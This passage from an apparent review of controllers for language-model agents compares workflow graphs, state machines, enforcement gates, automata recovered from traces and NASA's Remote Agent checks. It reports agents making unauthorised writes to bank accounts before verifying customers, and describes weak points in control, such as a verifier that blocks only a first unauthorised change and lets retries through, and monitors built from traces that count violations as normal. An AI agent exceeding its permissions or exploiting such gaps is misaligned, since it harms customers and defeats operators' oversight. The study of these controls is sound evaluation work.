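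On the full set of 114 Telecom tasks, PolicyGuide raised Pass^4 from 0.19 to 0.61. On the full Retail set, it raised Pass^4 only from 0.596 to 0.614, a difference that could easily be chance. Kang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the domains' policies. By their count, 54% of the Telecom requirements involve an action that must follow the outcome of another, compared with 4% in Retail and 5% in Airline. Most Retail rules are conditions that the agent can check in any sequence before it changes a customer's order, so tracking its position in the workflow helps less.

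A separate check of whether the agent followed the procedure shows a benefit that the final database does not. Two authors independently wrote rules for the correct order of steps in Telecom and then reconciled them. The plain loop both solved the task and followed the procedure in 28 of 160 runs, compared with 63 for the version with the graph in the prompt and 90 for PolicyGuide. Putting the graph in the prompt thus made the agent follow the procedure in more of the runs it solved, even though it solved about as many tasks as the plain loop. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent broke a rule in 52 of the 142 runs in which it solved the task.

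PolicyGuide is mostly advisory, because it blocks only the agent's first unauthorised change to the data after each customer message and lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 saved conversations, all 13 retries went through. Its scores are therefore measured success rates, unlike the guarantees discussed in the section on Soteria. The verifier adds about 40 cents to the cost of an airline conversation and makes tasks take five to six times as long.

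### Authors, baselines and private tests

In both experiments, a language model wrote the graphs before testing. Luo and colleagues reviewed theirs, and Kang and colleagues checked theirs without editing them. The researchers are therefore less likely to have adjusted a graph to fit particular test cases. However, the Telecom benchmark favours workflows, because Barres and colleagues had language models write its policy from the tasks and their solutions. A graph compiled from that policy will probably contain a branch for nearly every fault in the test, but real customers also have problems that no manual covers.

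STAGE's baseline was also at a disadvantage because its cheaper models received the original policy text, while STAGE used a version that Opus 4.8, an expensive model, had divided into small tasks. A baseline with a checklist written by Opus would have been fairer. This objection does not apply to the partial versions of STAGE, which used the same graphs, or to PolicyGuide's main test, in which GPT 5.4 both wrote and ran the graph.

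The plain loop in PolicyGuide's test may also have been weak. GPT 5.4 solved 38% of Telecom tasks in single runs, whereas Barres and colleagues reported 49% a year earlier for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two teams may have used different settings or scoring, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but PolicyGuide's gain might have been smaller over a better-tuned loop.

Smart Dispute and Paystub Fraud are private sets of 50 and 51 synthetic cases based on the bank's own policies, so nobody outside the bank can rerun them. They account for six of STAGE's 18 comparisons and for its largest gain, 66 points. The other twelve use public tasks, but Luo and colleagues have not released the prompts and code that build the graphs. The 18 comparisons share only five graphs, so they are not independent of one another. The Retail and Telecom scores are consistent with 40 tasks each, which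 would make Gemma's 10-point gain on Retail a difference of four tasks. The Telecom gains of 30 points or more are much harder to attribute to chance.

Luo and colleagues chose the models in STAGE's tests for their low price, and none was a leading one. PolicyGuide's airline test included a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.72 in the plain loop and 0.78 with PolicyGuide. It also scored 0.78 with PolicyGuard, a simpler system from the same researchers that checks only calls that change data. A good model may therefore gain little from a workflow graph on tasks like these. In the next section's experiments, some agents did worse with a state machine than without one.

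## Experiments in which a state machine lowered task success

In one test of banking customer service, a hand-written state machine made four of five models solve significantly fewer tasks, even though the models had every document they needed. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared the state machine with an ordinary agent loop and with an agent that had the procedures only as text.

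### Three versions of a banking agent

The test used τ-Knowledge, a set of 97 banking tasks built on τ-bench. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task needs about 19 of them on average. Many tools appear only in these documents, and their names end in a random number, so an agent can't guess them. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and an agent solves a task only if the final database is exactly right.

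The plain loop received the benchmark's standard prompt. The declarative agent received the same prompt and three text files on banking procedures, handling a conversation and searching the documents. The files total about 4,600 tokens and follow a format that Anthropic calls Agent Skills. Nothing forces the model to obey them.

The third agent ran under a state machine with seven consecutive phases: GREETING, TRIAGE, VERIFICATION, PLANNING, EXECUTION, CONFIRMATION and COMPLETE. A branch called ADVISORY handled requests for information, and ESCALATE ended cases in which a tool kept failing. In each phase, the controller added a short instruction to the prompt and offered the model only that phase's tools. Code chose the next phase based on stored data, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's identity.

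Lim and colleagues tested each agent with five fairly small or cheap models under two conditions. With perfect retrieval, the prompt contained the documents the task required. With ordinary retrieval, the agent had to search for them using embeddings, which match texts by meaning. Each combination ran once per task, so the table gives Pass^1, in percent with 95% intervals. The last two columns give the change from the plain loop in percentage points, counting only tasks that both agents completed without a technical failure.

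| Retrieval | Model | Plain loop | State machine | Change with state machine | Change with skill files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2 (36.5–56.3) | 20.0 (13.0–29.4) | −27.3 | +2.2 |
| Perfect | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7 (42.6–62.5) | 38.8 (28.8–49.7) | −18.7 | −3.3 |
| Perfect | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28.1 (20.1–37.8) | 14.7 (9.0–23.2) | −13.7 | 0.0 |
| Perfect | Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8 (13.9–30.0) | 18.8 (12.2–27.7) | −2.1 | −3.1 |
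| Perfect | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 (17.4–34.5) | 5.3 (2.3–11.9) | −20.2 | −9.4 |
| Ordinary | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 21.1 (14.1–30.3) | 7.5 (3.7–14.7) | −14.1 | −1.1 |
| Ordinary | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 14.7 (9.0–23.2) | 13.7 (8.2–22.0) | −1.1 | +4.2 |
| Ordinary | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 5.2 (2.2–11.6) | 6.2 (2.9–13.0) | +1.0 | +5.2 |
| Ordinary | Qwen3.5-Flash | 7.3 (3.6–14.3) | 9.4 (5.0–16.9) | +2.1 | +7.3 |
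| Ordinary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2 (2.9–13.0) | 4.2 (1.6–10.2) | −2.1 | 0.0 |

With perfect retrieval, the state machine lowered every model's score, and only Qwen's loss was small enough to be due to chance. Across all five models, the state machine solved 22 tasks that the plain loop failed but failed 95 that the plain loop solved, a net loss of 16 points (95% interval roughly 12 to 21). With ordinary retrieval, the counts were 24 and 37, a net loss of about 3 points (95% interval from a loss of 6 to a gain of about half a point), and only DeepSeek-v4-Pro did clearly worse. These pooled intervals treat each model's attempt at a task as independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.

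Skill files improved one of five models with perfect retrieval and three of five with ordinary retrieval, but no individual model's gain was significant. The only significant change was Haiku's 9.4-point drop with perfect retrieval. Pooled across the models, the files lowered scores by about 3 points with perfect retrieval (from a loss of 7 to a gain of 1) and raised them by about 3 with ordinary retrieval (from 0 to 6).

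Lim and colleagues conclude that instructions and structure help mainly by supplying information the agent lacks, so they help more when the search returns the wrong documents. The results for skill files support this, since the files contain procedures that a failed search would have missed. The explanation is less convincing for the state machine, which adds little information. The state machine lowered success less under ordinary retrieval, but this may be a floor effect, because a model that solves 5% of tasks can lose at most five percentage points.

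### Why success fell

Wrong arguments in tool calls that change data explain part of the drop in task success. Half the tasks need eight or more such calls, and one wrong argument usually makes the task fail. The state machine lowered the share of calls with correct arguments in nine of the ten combinations of model and retrieval. With perfect retrieval, the share fell from 72% to 53% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro and from 52% to 17% for Haiku. Skill files raised the share in all ten combinations.

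Lim and colleagues do not isolate what made the tool-call arguments worse, but two features of the controller may have contributed. It hides tools that do not belong to the current phase, so a model in the wrong phase may lack the one it needs. In some phases it also rejects text replies and forces the model to call a tool, so a model that would otherwise ask the customer for a missing detail may have to invent it.

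The state machine also led to more repeated failures. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro and perfect retrieval, the share of tasks in which the agent made four or more consecutive failed calls to the same tool rose from 1.1% to 6.7%. Lim and colleagues describe this as the machine working against the model instead of guiding it. But this 5.6-point increase can account for only a small part of the 27-point loss in task success.

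### Whether compliance rose in exchange

A bank might accept fewer completed tasks if the agent no longer changed accounts without first checking who the customer was. Lim and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which an agent made at least one such unauthorized write. The state machine significantly reduced this share only for Haiku, and in one case raised it. The table shows, in percent of tasks, the four combinations in which either version made a significant difference.

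| Model and retrieval | Plain loop | Skill files | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, perfect | 41.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, ordinary | 14.6 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, ordinary | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |

The other models rarely made unauthorized writes even without the state machine, so it lowered their task success without any benefit. With perfect retrieval, the state machine reduced Haiku's violations by 30 points, but it also reduced task success by 20 points, leaving an agent that solved one task in twenty. Skill files were a better tradeoff, reducing violations by 26 points and success by 9.

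These rates also depend on the simulated customer. With perfect retrieval, Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorized writes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. DeepSeek-v4-Pro played every customer in the table, so comparisons within it are fair, but the percentages might differ with real people.

The deterministic controller had a verification phase but still let some unauthorized writes through, because it checked the customer's verification when it chose the phase and did not check the write itself. If the agent was in EXECUTION without a verified customer, the code sent it back to VERIFICATION, but a write from a wrongly assigned phase could still reach the database. The refund machine would have blocked such a write because it looks up the current state and event before running anything.

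Lim and colleagues then built an agent with that kind of refusal. They removed the phases, gave the plain loop all its tools and added one rule that blocks every write until the identity check has succeeded and tells the model to verify first. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro and perfect retrieval, none of 467 writes came before verification, as the code guarantees. The rule did not lower task success, which was 49.0%, compared with 46.2% for the plain loop and 20.0% for the phase machine. The cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents. They did not repeat the test with Haiku, whose frequent violations would have triggered the rule much more often.

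This agent is also a state machine. Its states are UNVERIFIED and VERIFIED, and it refuses one important combination of state and action. It is more like the two-state code freeze than a workflow, because it restricts one kind of action and leaves the order of everything else to the model.

### From showing the state to enforcing it

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) kept the task and its rules the same and varied only what the controller did with the state. In their test, a user gives the agent a project plan, such as a purchase in 10 or 15 steps, some of which depend on others. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again without wanting it repeated. The agent succeeds only if it carries out every due step exactly once and nothing else.

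There were four versions, which Zhang and colleagues call rungs of a ladder:

1. The agent has only the plan and the conversation.
2. The controller also shows an accurate checklist of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.
3. The controller tells the agent what the state implies for the current request, for example that the step is already done and it should not repeat it.
4. The controller gives the same instruction and also refuses any action that violates the state.

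In the last two versions, the model first turns the plan into a graph of steps. The controller marks a step as done only when it has a valid receipt for the work. A separate model call, the matcher, identifies which step each message refers to. All four versions used the same model, plan and test conversations. The table shows the percentage of 10-step projects that succeeded, with 95% intervals, from 128 projects per cell. "Thinking" means the model reasons before each reply.

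| Version | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25 (18–33) | 38 (30–47) | 80 (72–86) |
| Checklist | 32 (25–41) | 55 (47–64) | 80 (73–86) |
| Instruction | 68 (59–75) | 84 (76–89) | 88 (81–92) |
| Enforcement | 98 (94–100) | 98 (94–100) | 95 (90–98) |

With thinking off, both models did best under enforcement, and it helped the smaller one more. With thinking on, the difference between instruction and enforcement could be due to chance, and instruction was slightly ahead on the 15-step projects (95% against 93%). DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 of its projects from the conversation alone when thinking was on and the plan said that each step happens once, so a gate could not have improved that result.

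An accurate checklist helped Qwen3-235B surprisingly little. The model often treated a second mention of a finished step as a new instruction, checked that the step's prerequisites were complete and did the work again. On the 10-step projects, it succeeded 70% of the time when it kept its own unverified list, compared with 55% when it used the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing the state down constrains a model's behaviour more than reading it does.

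The high scores with enforcement measure the controller more than the agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a program that has no memory and tries to carry out every request. It succeeded 99 to 100% of the time when the controller enforced the rules. This test suits enforcement unusually well because almost every possible mistake breaks a rule that the controller can check.

### When the controller misreads the request

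Success with the gates fell sharply when another model reworded the user's messages. On 64 of the 15-step projects, it fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with instruction. The versions without a gate did not change significantly. The matcher misidentified only 29 of 1,216 requests in the enforcement runs, mostly by confusing one equipment purchase with another. But one error can fail a whole project, because the controller then reports an unfinished step as done, with no indication of uncertainty, and the agent acts on that report. The same model usually interpreted the reworded messages correctly when it read them directly.

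On PM-Bench, enforcement made Qwen3.6-35B perform worse than it did with no help. The benchmark tests whether an agent remembers to act on an earlier intention when a cue for it appears in later text. Recognising the cue requires judgement, and a record of finished steps does not help with that. The model scored 63% with the conversation alone, 72% with either the checklist or the instruction, and 55% when the controller enforced the matcher's judgement. In an average run, the gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices, and 17 of those choices were correct.

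Enforcement did help on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where Zhang and colleagues built a gate from the airline's policy. The gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% (95% interval for the gain, 4 to 26 points). Showing the model the state without the gate raised it to 52%, so the gate's refusals may have added little. The smaller Qwen model gained nothing from the gate because it rarely attempted actions that broke the policy. A gate can only prevent errors that the agent would otherwise make and that the recorded state can reveal, and it adds new errors whenever that state is wrong.

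### ChromaFlow: more planning and no gain

In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) also found that extra control did not improve task success, although the experiment did not test a state machine. ChromaFlow is an agent with a planner that chooses among search, documents, code and other tools. Its first version correctly answered 29 of 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. A version with more planning and recovery steps correctly answered 27. It missed six questions that the first version got right and got right four that the first version missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

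Mittal ran each version once, with different random seeds, so the result doesn't show that the added steps reduced accuracy. The steps did not visibly help, though, and logged program errors rose from 62 to 141 while the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232. Many retries repeated calls that could not succeed, such as a request to an unavailable service. A later version with stricter controls, including a check that the search service worked before the test began, answered 30 questions, only one more than the original.

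### Situations the designer did not foresee

Prescribed steps restricted the coding agents in early versions of OpenAI's Symphony. More generally, a state machine fixed in advance has no state for a situation its author never considered. The controller can refuse an unexpected event, but that doesn't give the agent a next step.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle from child psychology. A detector lights up when the right objects are on it, and the agent has to find out which objects count and whether the detector needs all of them or any one. After a set number of successes, the rule changes without warning. The agent may submit its answer at any time, so it can stop before it notices the change.

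The experiment compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the task description. The second followed a fixed state machine with four states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The model proposed each change of state, and code accepted only declared transitions. The third agent started with the same machine, but a smaller model checked for signs that the machine was inadequate. If the smaller model judged that a rule had stopped working, code added a fifth state for investigating the change and told the agent about it.

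In the harder version of the puzzle, with 50 runs per agent, the fixed machine had the lowest accuracy:

| Result in percent | No machine | Fixed machine | Machine extended during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in all runs | 70 | 68 | 90 |
| Runs that ended just as the rule changed | 14 | 28 | 6 |
| Correct answers when the agent saw evidence after the change | 73 | 94 | 95 |

The fixed machine helped the agent search methodically, and the agent usually found the right answer when it saw evidence of the new rule. But the methodical search also triggered the rule change more often, in 94% of runs compared with 74% without a machine. The machine had no state for a rule change, and in 28% of runs the agent submitted the old answer before testing again. An added state for rule changes, or the message announcing that state, prevented most of these errors.

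The experiment does not show that an agent can invent missing states. People had written four possible additional states beforehand, including the one for a changed rule, and the message told the agent that the rule appeared to have changed. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could have included all four from the start. They prefer a small initial machine but did not test the larger fixed one, so adding states during the run may have been unnecessary.

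Their other additions were less useful. When the detector worked only 70% of the time, the watcher detected the randomness in 77% of runs, but the extended agent scored 73%, while the other two each scored 77%. A new state helps little if its instructions don't help the model solve the problem. All the results come from one family of models, and the researchers, all affiliated with the company Amigo AI, refined the puzzle and the machine together over many runs.

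A machine that can add only prewritten states is still finite, so a reviewer can draw every possible addition into one larger diagram, make the new transitions depend on the watcher's decision, and check the whole diagram before the agent runs. If the agent wrote its own states, the reviewer could not do this, and the controller would need some fixed rules that no new state could override, such as never paying without approval.

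### Was the machine badly drawn?

Defenders of state machines can object that Lim and colleagues tested a poor one, so their results show little about the method. The paper's code listings give this objection some support. The controller keeps a list of the customer's requests and removes one after each successful tool call in EXECUTION. But a single request can need several calls, so the machine could leave EXECUTION after two successful calls with two requests half finished.

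When a request mentions both a credit limit increase and a dispute, another rule always puts the increase first. This makes sense if the customer wants to file a new dispute, because a pending dispute blocks the increase. But if a dispute is already open, the agent has to resolve it before raising the limit, so the rule gives the wrong order. The listings also send an agent whose document searches keep failing to ADVISORY, a phase for questions, even if the customer asked for a transaction.

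The machine was also much more general than those in STAGE and PolicyGuide, whose graphs came from the written policy for each task. Lim and colleagues used the same phases for every banking request and kept the full standard prompt in all of them. STAGE had not helped Haiku when the model received the whole policy at each step, so a poor result with Haiku here is less surprising.

Still, defenders can use this reply to excuse any failure unless they say beforehand what a good state machine looks like. Lim and colleagues designed their machine around failures that the benchmark's creators had documented, and many developers would probably have produced something similar. If competent developers often design machines that lower task success, that is a drawback of the method. The rule that blocked unverified writes made the agent safer but not measurably better at the tasks, so it doesn't settle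 the matter either.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations, because they deliberately introduced errors into the state their enforcement gate relied on. Success fell from 98% to 72% with about one error per project, and to 41% with about two. Wrong states alone can therefore cause losses as large as those in the banking test. However, nobody has measured how often the machine in that test was in the wrong phase, so it is unknown whether wrong states caused the losses there.

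A direct test would be to rerun the banking machine and have a person who can see the whole case supply the correct phase at every turn. If success returned to the plain loop's level, the cause would be the code that chose the phases. If it stayed low, the cause would be something the phases impose, such as the hidden tools or the forced tool calls.

That would still test only one machine. To test the method, several teams would have to design machines from the bank's documents without seeing the 97 tasks, and each machine would have to block forbidden writes when the agent makes a tool call. Every model would then attempt each task several times, with and without each machine. If nearly all the machines lowered success, it would be hard to keep blaming poor design. If some raised it and others lowered it, the defenders would be right that design matters, and developers would need a way to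 recognise a good machine before using it.

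## Recovering a state machine from the records of agents that have none

The state machines in the previous sections existed before the agent ran. Most agents run in a loop without a state machine, but their operators often keep a record, or trace, of each run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) built state machines from such traces alone and used them to predict an agent's next action and whether a run would fail.

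### From messages to action names

A trace contains every message between the model, its tools and the user. Cho and colleagues replace each message with a short name. A message that calls a tool gets the tool's name, and a command typed as text gets a category such as `search` or `edit`. Any other message is named after its sender's role and type of content. Fixed rules assign the names, so this step needs no language model. One run of a coding agent, for example, becomes `user, search, user, edit, user, execute, user, edit, user, submit`, where most `user` messages carry the output of the previous command.

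The names leave out what an action was applied to. For SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes reported bugs, the researchers grouped 175 different commands into seven categories. A harmless command and a destructive one can therefore have the same name, and any state machine built from the names will represent them as the same action.

### Merging three runs

Suppose a refund agent without a controller has left three kinds of trace, each recorded ten times:

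1. `lookup, approve, pay, reply`
2. `lookup, reply`
3. `lookup, approve, lookup, pay, reply`

In the third, the agent looks up the customer's bank details after staff have approved the refund.

The construction starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a run. The first trace needs a start state and four more. The second shares its first step with the first trace and adds one state. The third shares two steps and adds three states, for a total of nine. The tree accepts only these three runs and any run that stops partway through one of them.

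Next, the program merges all states that the agent reached by the same action. The two states after `lookup` become one, as do the two after `pay` and the three after `reply`. Five states remain:

| State (last action) | Actions that may follow |
|---|---|
| start | `lookup` |
| `lookup` | `approve`, `pay`, `reply` |
| `approve` | `lookup`, `pay` |
| `pay` | `reply` |
| `reply` | none |

Finally, the program deletes any transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless its state has no other transition. Here every transition occurs at least ten times, so it keeps all seven.

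The merged machine accepts the three original runs, but it also accepts `lookup, pay, reply`, a payment without approval that appears in no recorded run. The machine allows it because the lookup before approval and the lookup after approval are now the same state.

This happens because the machine's state records only the last action. The machine is a table of which action directly followed which. In process mining, the reconstruction of business processes from event records, such a table is called a directly-follows graph. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) showed that these graphs can mislead. In its simulation of 10,000 cases, customers paid once and staff confirmed the request once, in either order, but the graph contained a loop between payment and confirmation, as if a case could repeat them indefinitely.

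Better software could not remove the ambiguity entirely, because traces never show which sequences of actions are impossible. A one-state machine that allows every action at any time also accepts all three refund traces. In 1967 Gold proved that, in general, examples of accepted sequences alone are not enough to identify the underlying machine. A learner therefore has to assume something about how far to generalise, and Cho and colleagues assume that only the last action matters.

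### Twelve datasets

Cho and colleagues built each machine from 80% of a dataset's runs and tested it on the rest. The online version of *Automata from Agent Traces* gives these results:

| Dataset | Kind of task | Runs | Action names | States | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 1.000 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.999 |
| Mind2Web | websites | 500 | 7 | 8 | 1.000 |
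| WebArena | websites | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 0.997 |
| GUI-Odyssey | mobile apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 1.000 |
| Who & When | several agents | 184 | 8 | 9 | 1.000 |
| τ²-Bench Airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 1.000 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 1.000 |
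| τ²-Bench Telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 1.000 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 1.000 |

The machines are small, with 7 to 43 states, but we can infer little about the agents from this. The construction always creates one state per action name plus a start state, so the number of states depends on how finely the researchers named the actions.

Replay fitness is the fraction of a run's actions for which the machine has a transition from its current state. A dataset's fitness is the average over its runs. The lowest value, 0.997, means the machine had no transition for about three actions in a thousand. Every state counts as final, so a run that stops halfway can still score 1.

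### How much the machines exclude

High fitness alone is weak evidence, because a one-state machine that allows everything always scores 1.000. EDSM, an older learner, produced this machine from the same traces, and it had slightly higher fitness on SWE-agent than the 25-state machine.

A useful machine must also reject sequences that the agent would not produce. The 25-state machine has transitions for only about 51 of the 600 possible pairs of state and action name. In the researchers' tests, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose actions had been shuffled.

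These tests are easier to pass than they sound. A machine that allowed half of all pairs would accept a random sequence of 20 actions only about once in a million times. Shuffling a real run also breaks the alternation between commands and replies. In a run with ten of each, only 2 of the 184,756 possible arrangements alternate throughout. The machine can therefore reject nearly all shuffled runs without learning anything about the order of the commands. A harder test would shuffle the commands and leave the replies in place.

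The machines probably restrict that order only loosely. The Retail machine has a state that allows 16 of its 18 actions next, and the SWE-agent machine has one that allows 15 of 24. These are probably the states after a reply, where the machine no longer records which command the reply belongs to.

Cho and colleagues also removed single actions from real runs, the test most relevant to a skipped safety check. The machine rejected 97% of the altered runs for SWE-agent but only 61% for Telecom. An agent that skips a check usually leaves out both the call and the reply, so calls and replies still alternate, and real omissions may be harder to detect than the single-action removals tested here.

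### RPNI and Alergia

RPNI, a learner from 1992, starts from the same prefix tree but relies on examples of forbidden sequences to decide which states not to merge. Agent traces contain no such examples. In this comparison, RPNI merged very little and usually reached its 120-second limit. Its SWE-agent machine had 59,510 states and a fitness of 0.646. The researchers' machine is 2,380 times smaller, but this mainly shows that RPNI is unsuited to the data.

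Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, is a fairer comparison because it needs only examples of what happened. It merges two states if the actions that follow them are statistically similar. Its state machines had about the same fitness but more states (35 for SWE-agent and 149 for WebArena, compared with 25 for each).

Cho and colleagues consider the smaller number of states an advantage, since each state then has more observations. They also found that Alergia's machines gave worse failure predictions on eight of nine datasets. But extra states can store useful history. Given enough refund traces, Alergia could assign the two lookups to separate states, because only the second leads to a payment. It would then reject the unapproved payment that the five-state machine accepts.

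*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applied Alergia to an agent that looks for security holes in test computers. In the model learned for one computer, after the agent found a way to gain full control, it used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. *ATLAS* also used the learned models to advise a smaller language model. With the best of four methods, the smaller model's successes rose from 3 to 17 out of 60 attempts. With the other three, it succeeded between 1 and 5 times.

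### Predicting the next action

For predicting an agent's next action, the machine is practically equivalent to a table of how often each action follows another, but it can still be useful to a language model. On Retail, GPT-4.1-mini predicted the next action correctly 27.6% of the time when it saw only the run so far. Accuracy rose to 52.9% when the prompt also included typical sequences from successful runs, and to 65.1% when it instead included the machine's most likely next actions. With the whole machine in the prompt, accuracy was only 52.2%. As in the STAGE experiments, the model did better with only the information for its current step. The researchers chose the best format using Retail, so 65.1% is probably optimistic. However, the same format also beat the typical sequences on the other seven datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 points.

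### Predicting failure from part of a run

Fitness does not predict failure, because failed runs follow the machine's transitions as closely as successful ones do. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured how unusual each transition was. If an action follows the current state with probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p*, so an action with a one-in-eight chance scores 3 bits. They combined these scores with other data for each state, such as error rates and message lengths.

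They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. For complete runs, AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with 0.80 for SWE-agent. A simpler predictor for SWE-agent, which used the state data without the surprise scores, gave these results on partial runs:

| Share of the run seen | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
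|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.773 |

The test set contained only 63 successful runs, so each figure has a 95% margin of about ±0.07. The partial scores may also be too high, because a run's quarter point can't be known until the run ends. Failed SWE-agent runs were longer on average, so their first quarter usually contains more actions, and this difference may reveal the outcome.

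Much of the predictive signal does not depend on the state machine. On complete SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the sequence of action names (counts, pairs and overall statistics) scored 0.793, while one based on the machine's states scored 0.813. The second predictor also had data on errors and message lengths, which could explain the difference.

Cho and colleagues then simulated a monitor that stops a run when it repeats itself too much, as measured by a cycle rate. The monitor scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Flagging every run scores 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. The published percentages imply these counts:

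| Rule | Failed runs flagged (of 337) | Successful runs flagged (of 63) | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag every run | 337 | 63 | start |
| the monitor | 322 | 53 | 32% of the run |
| cycle rate above 0.842 | 220 | 23 | 47% |
| cycle rate above 0.917 | 131 | 6 | 63% |
| cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 59% |

The monitor would have saved two thirds of the computation but would have stopped 53 of the 63 runs that were going to succeed. A threshold of 0.917 is more useful, since it catches over a third of the failures, though later, and stops few good runs. On WebArena, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones, so repetition is not a sign of failure everywhere.

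### When a transition is new

An action without a transition in the machine may be a fault, or it may be a legitimate step that is missing from the traces. Changing the language model is enough to produce such actions, even with the same tools and tasks. When the researchers built an Airline machine from one model's runs and replayed another model's runs on it, average fitness fell from 1.000 to 0.962. These runs have about 25 actions, so about one action per run had no transition.

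A single machine built from the runs of all four models scored 1.000 when replaying each model's runs. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. The evidence is weak because the combined machine contains nearly every transition that any of the models used.

More traces reduce the number of legitimate transitions that are missing, but rare ones require very large samples. If a machine has *r* true transitions and each appears in at least a share *p* of runs, then

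*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*)

independent runs are enough to observe all of them with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With 51 transitions, *p* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run in a thousand, the number rises to about 6,930. An agent's response to an unusual emergency may be rarer still.

### From a description to a rule

Unlike a declared machine, which limits what agents may do, a recovered machine describes what they did. If an agent often breaks a rule, the violation therefore appears as an ordinary transition. For example, a machine recovered from Claude Haiku 4.5's runs in the banking experiment would include unauthorised changes to data as normal transitions. A controller that used this machine to block every unlisted transition would allow these changes and block legitimate new paths.

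To find violations, a checker needs rules that don't come from the agent's behaviour. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks traces against human-written rules, such as one requiring a search before the final answer. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful disobedience* (2026), extracts rules from the agent's own instructions. In τ²-Bench runs, it found violations that outcome-only scores had missed.

A recovered machine can still serve as a first draft of a declared one. *TraceCompiler* (2026) describes software that turns traces into workflows for other runs to follow, and warns that irreversible actions need approval checks beyond those it tested. Somebody has to supply these checks, because the traces don't show which steps are mandatory. In the refund example, a reviewer should split `lookup` into one state before approval and one after it, and allow `pay` only from the second. Simply deleting the transition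 from `lookup` to `pay` would block the third kind of run, in which staff had approved the payment before the second lookup.

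## Checking a spacecraft's control agent: NASA's Remote Agent

Traces show only what an agent has already done, so a machine built from them, like ordinary testing, is unlikely to reveal a fault that depends on rare timing. Model checking can find such faults because it searches every order in which the parts of a program could act. In 1997, NASA researchers used it on part of Remote Agent, a program for controlling spacecraft. Two years later, another part of Remote Agent failed in space because of the same kind of error they had found.

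Ground teams normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. Remote Agent's operators gave it goals instead, and a planner on board worked out the activities. The planner could produce sequences of actions that nobody had tested, which is also a problem with agents built on language models, though Remote Agent did not contain one. A second component, the Executive, was the controller, which carried out the plan, ran many tasks at once and sent commands to the spacecraft. A third component, Livingstone, inferred the spacecraft's condition from sensor data and suggested repairs.

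NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including Remote Agent. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000) describe how they checked parts of the Executive in 1997 and again in 1999.

### Locks and a daemon

The Executive's tasks ran concurrently, so a scheduler could pause one at almost any point and let another continue. A task often needed some condition to hold, such as the camera being on, while another might try to switch the camera off. To prevent such conflicts, a task first had to lock the condition in a shared table.

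A locked condition could still fail, for example because a device switched itself off. Every task that relied on the condition then had to stop. A background program called the daemon detected these failures by comparing the lock table with a database of the conditions that currently held on board. It dealt with any mismatch, then waited for an event that signalled a change in the table or the database.

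### From code to a model that can be searched

To check a program, researchers first describe it as states and transitions. *Spin Model Checking* defines a state as the set of all the system's data values and control points, so it includes every variable and each task's position in its code. This combination, which can be called a "global state", includes more than a name such as PAYING. A transition is one step by one task.

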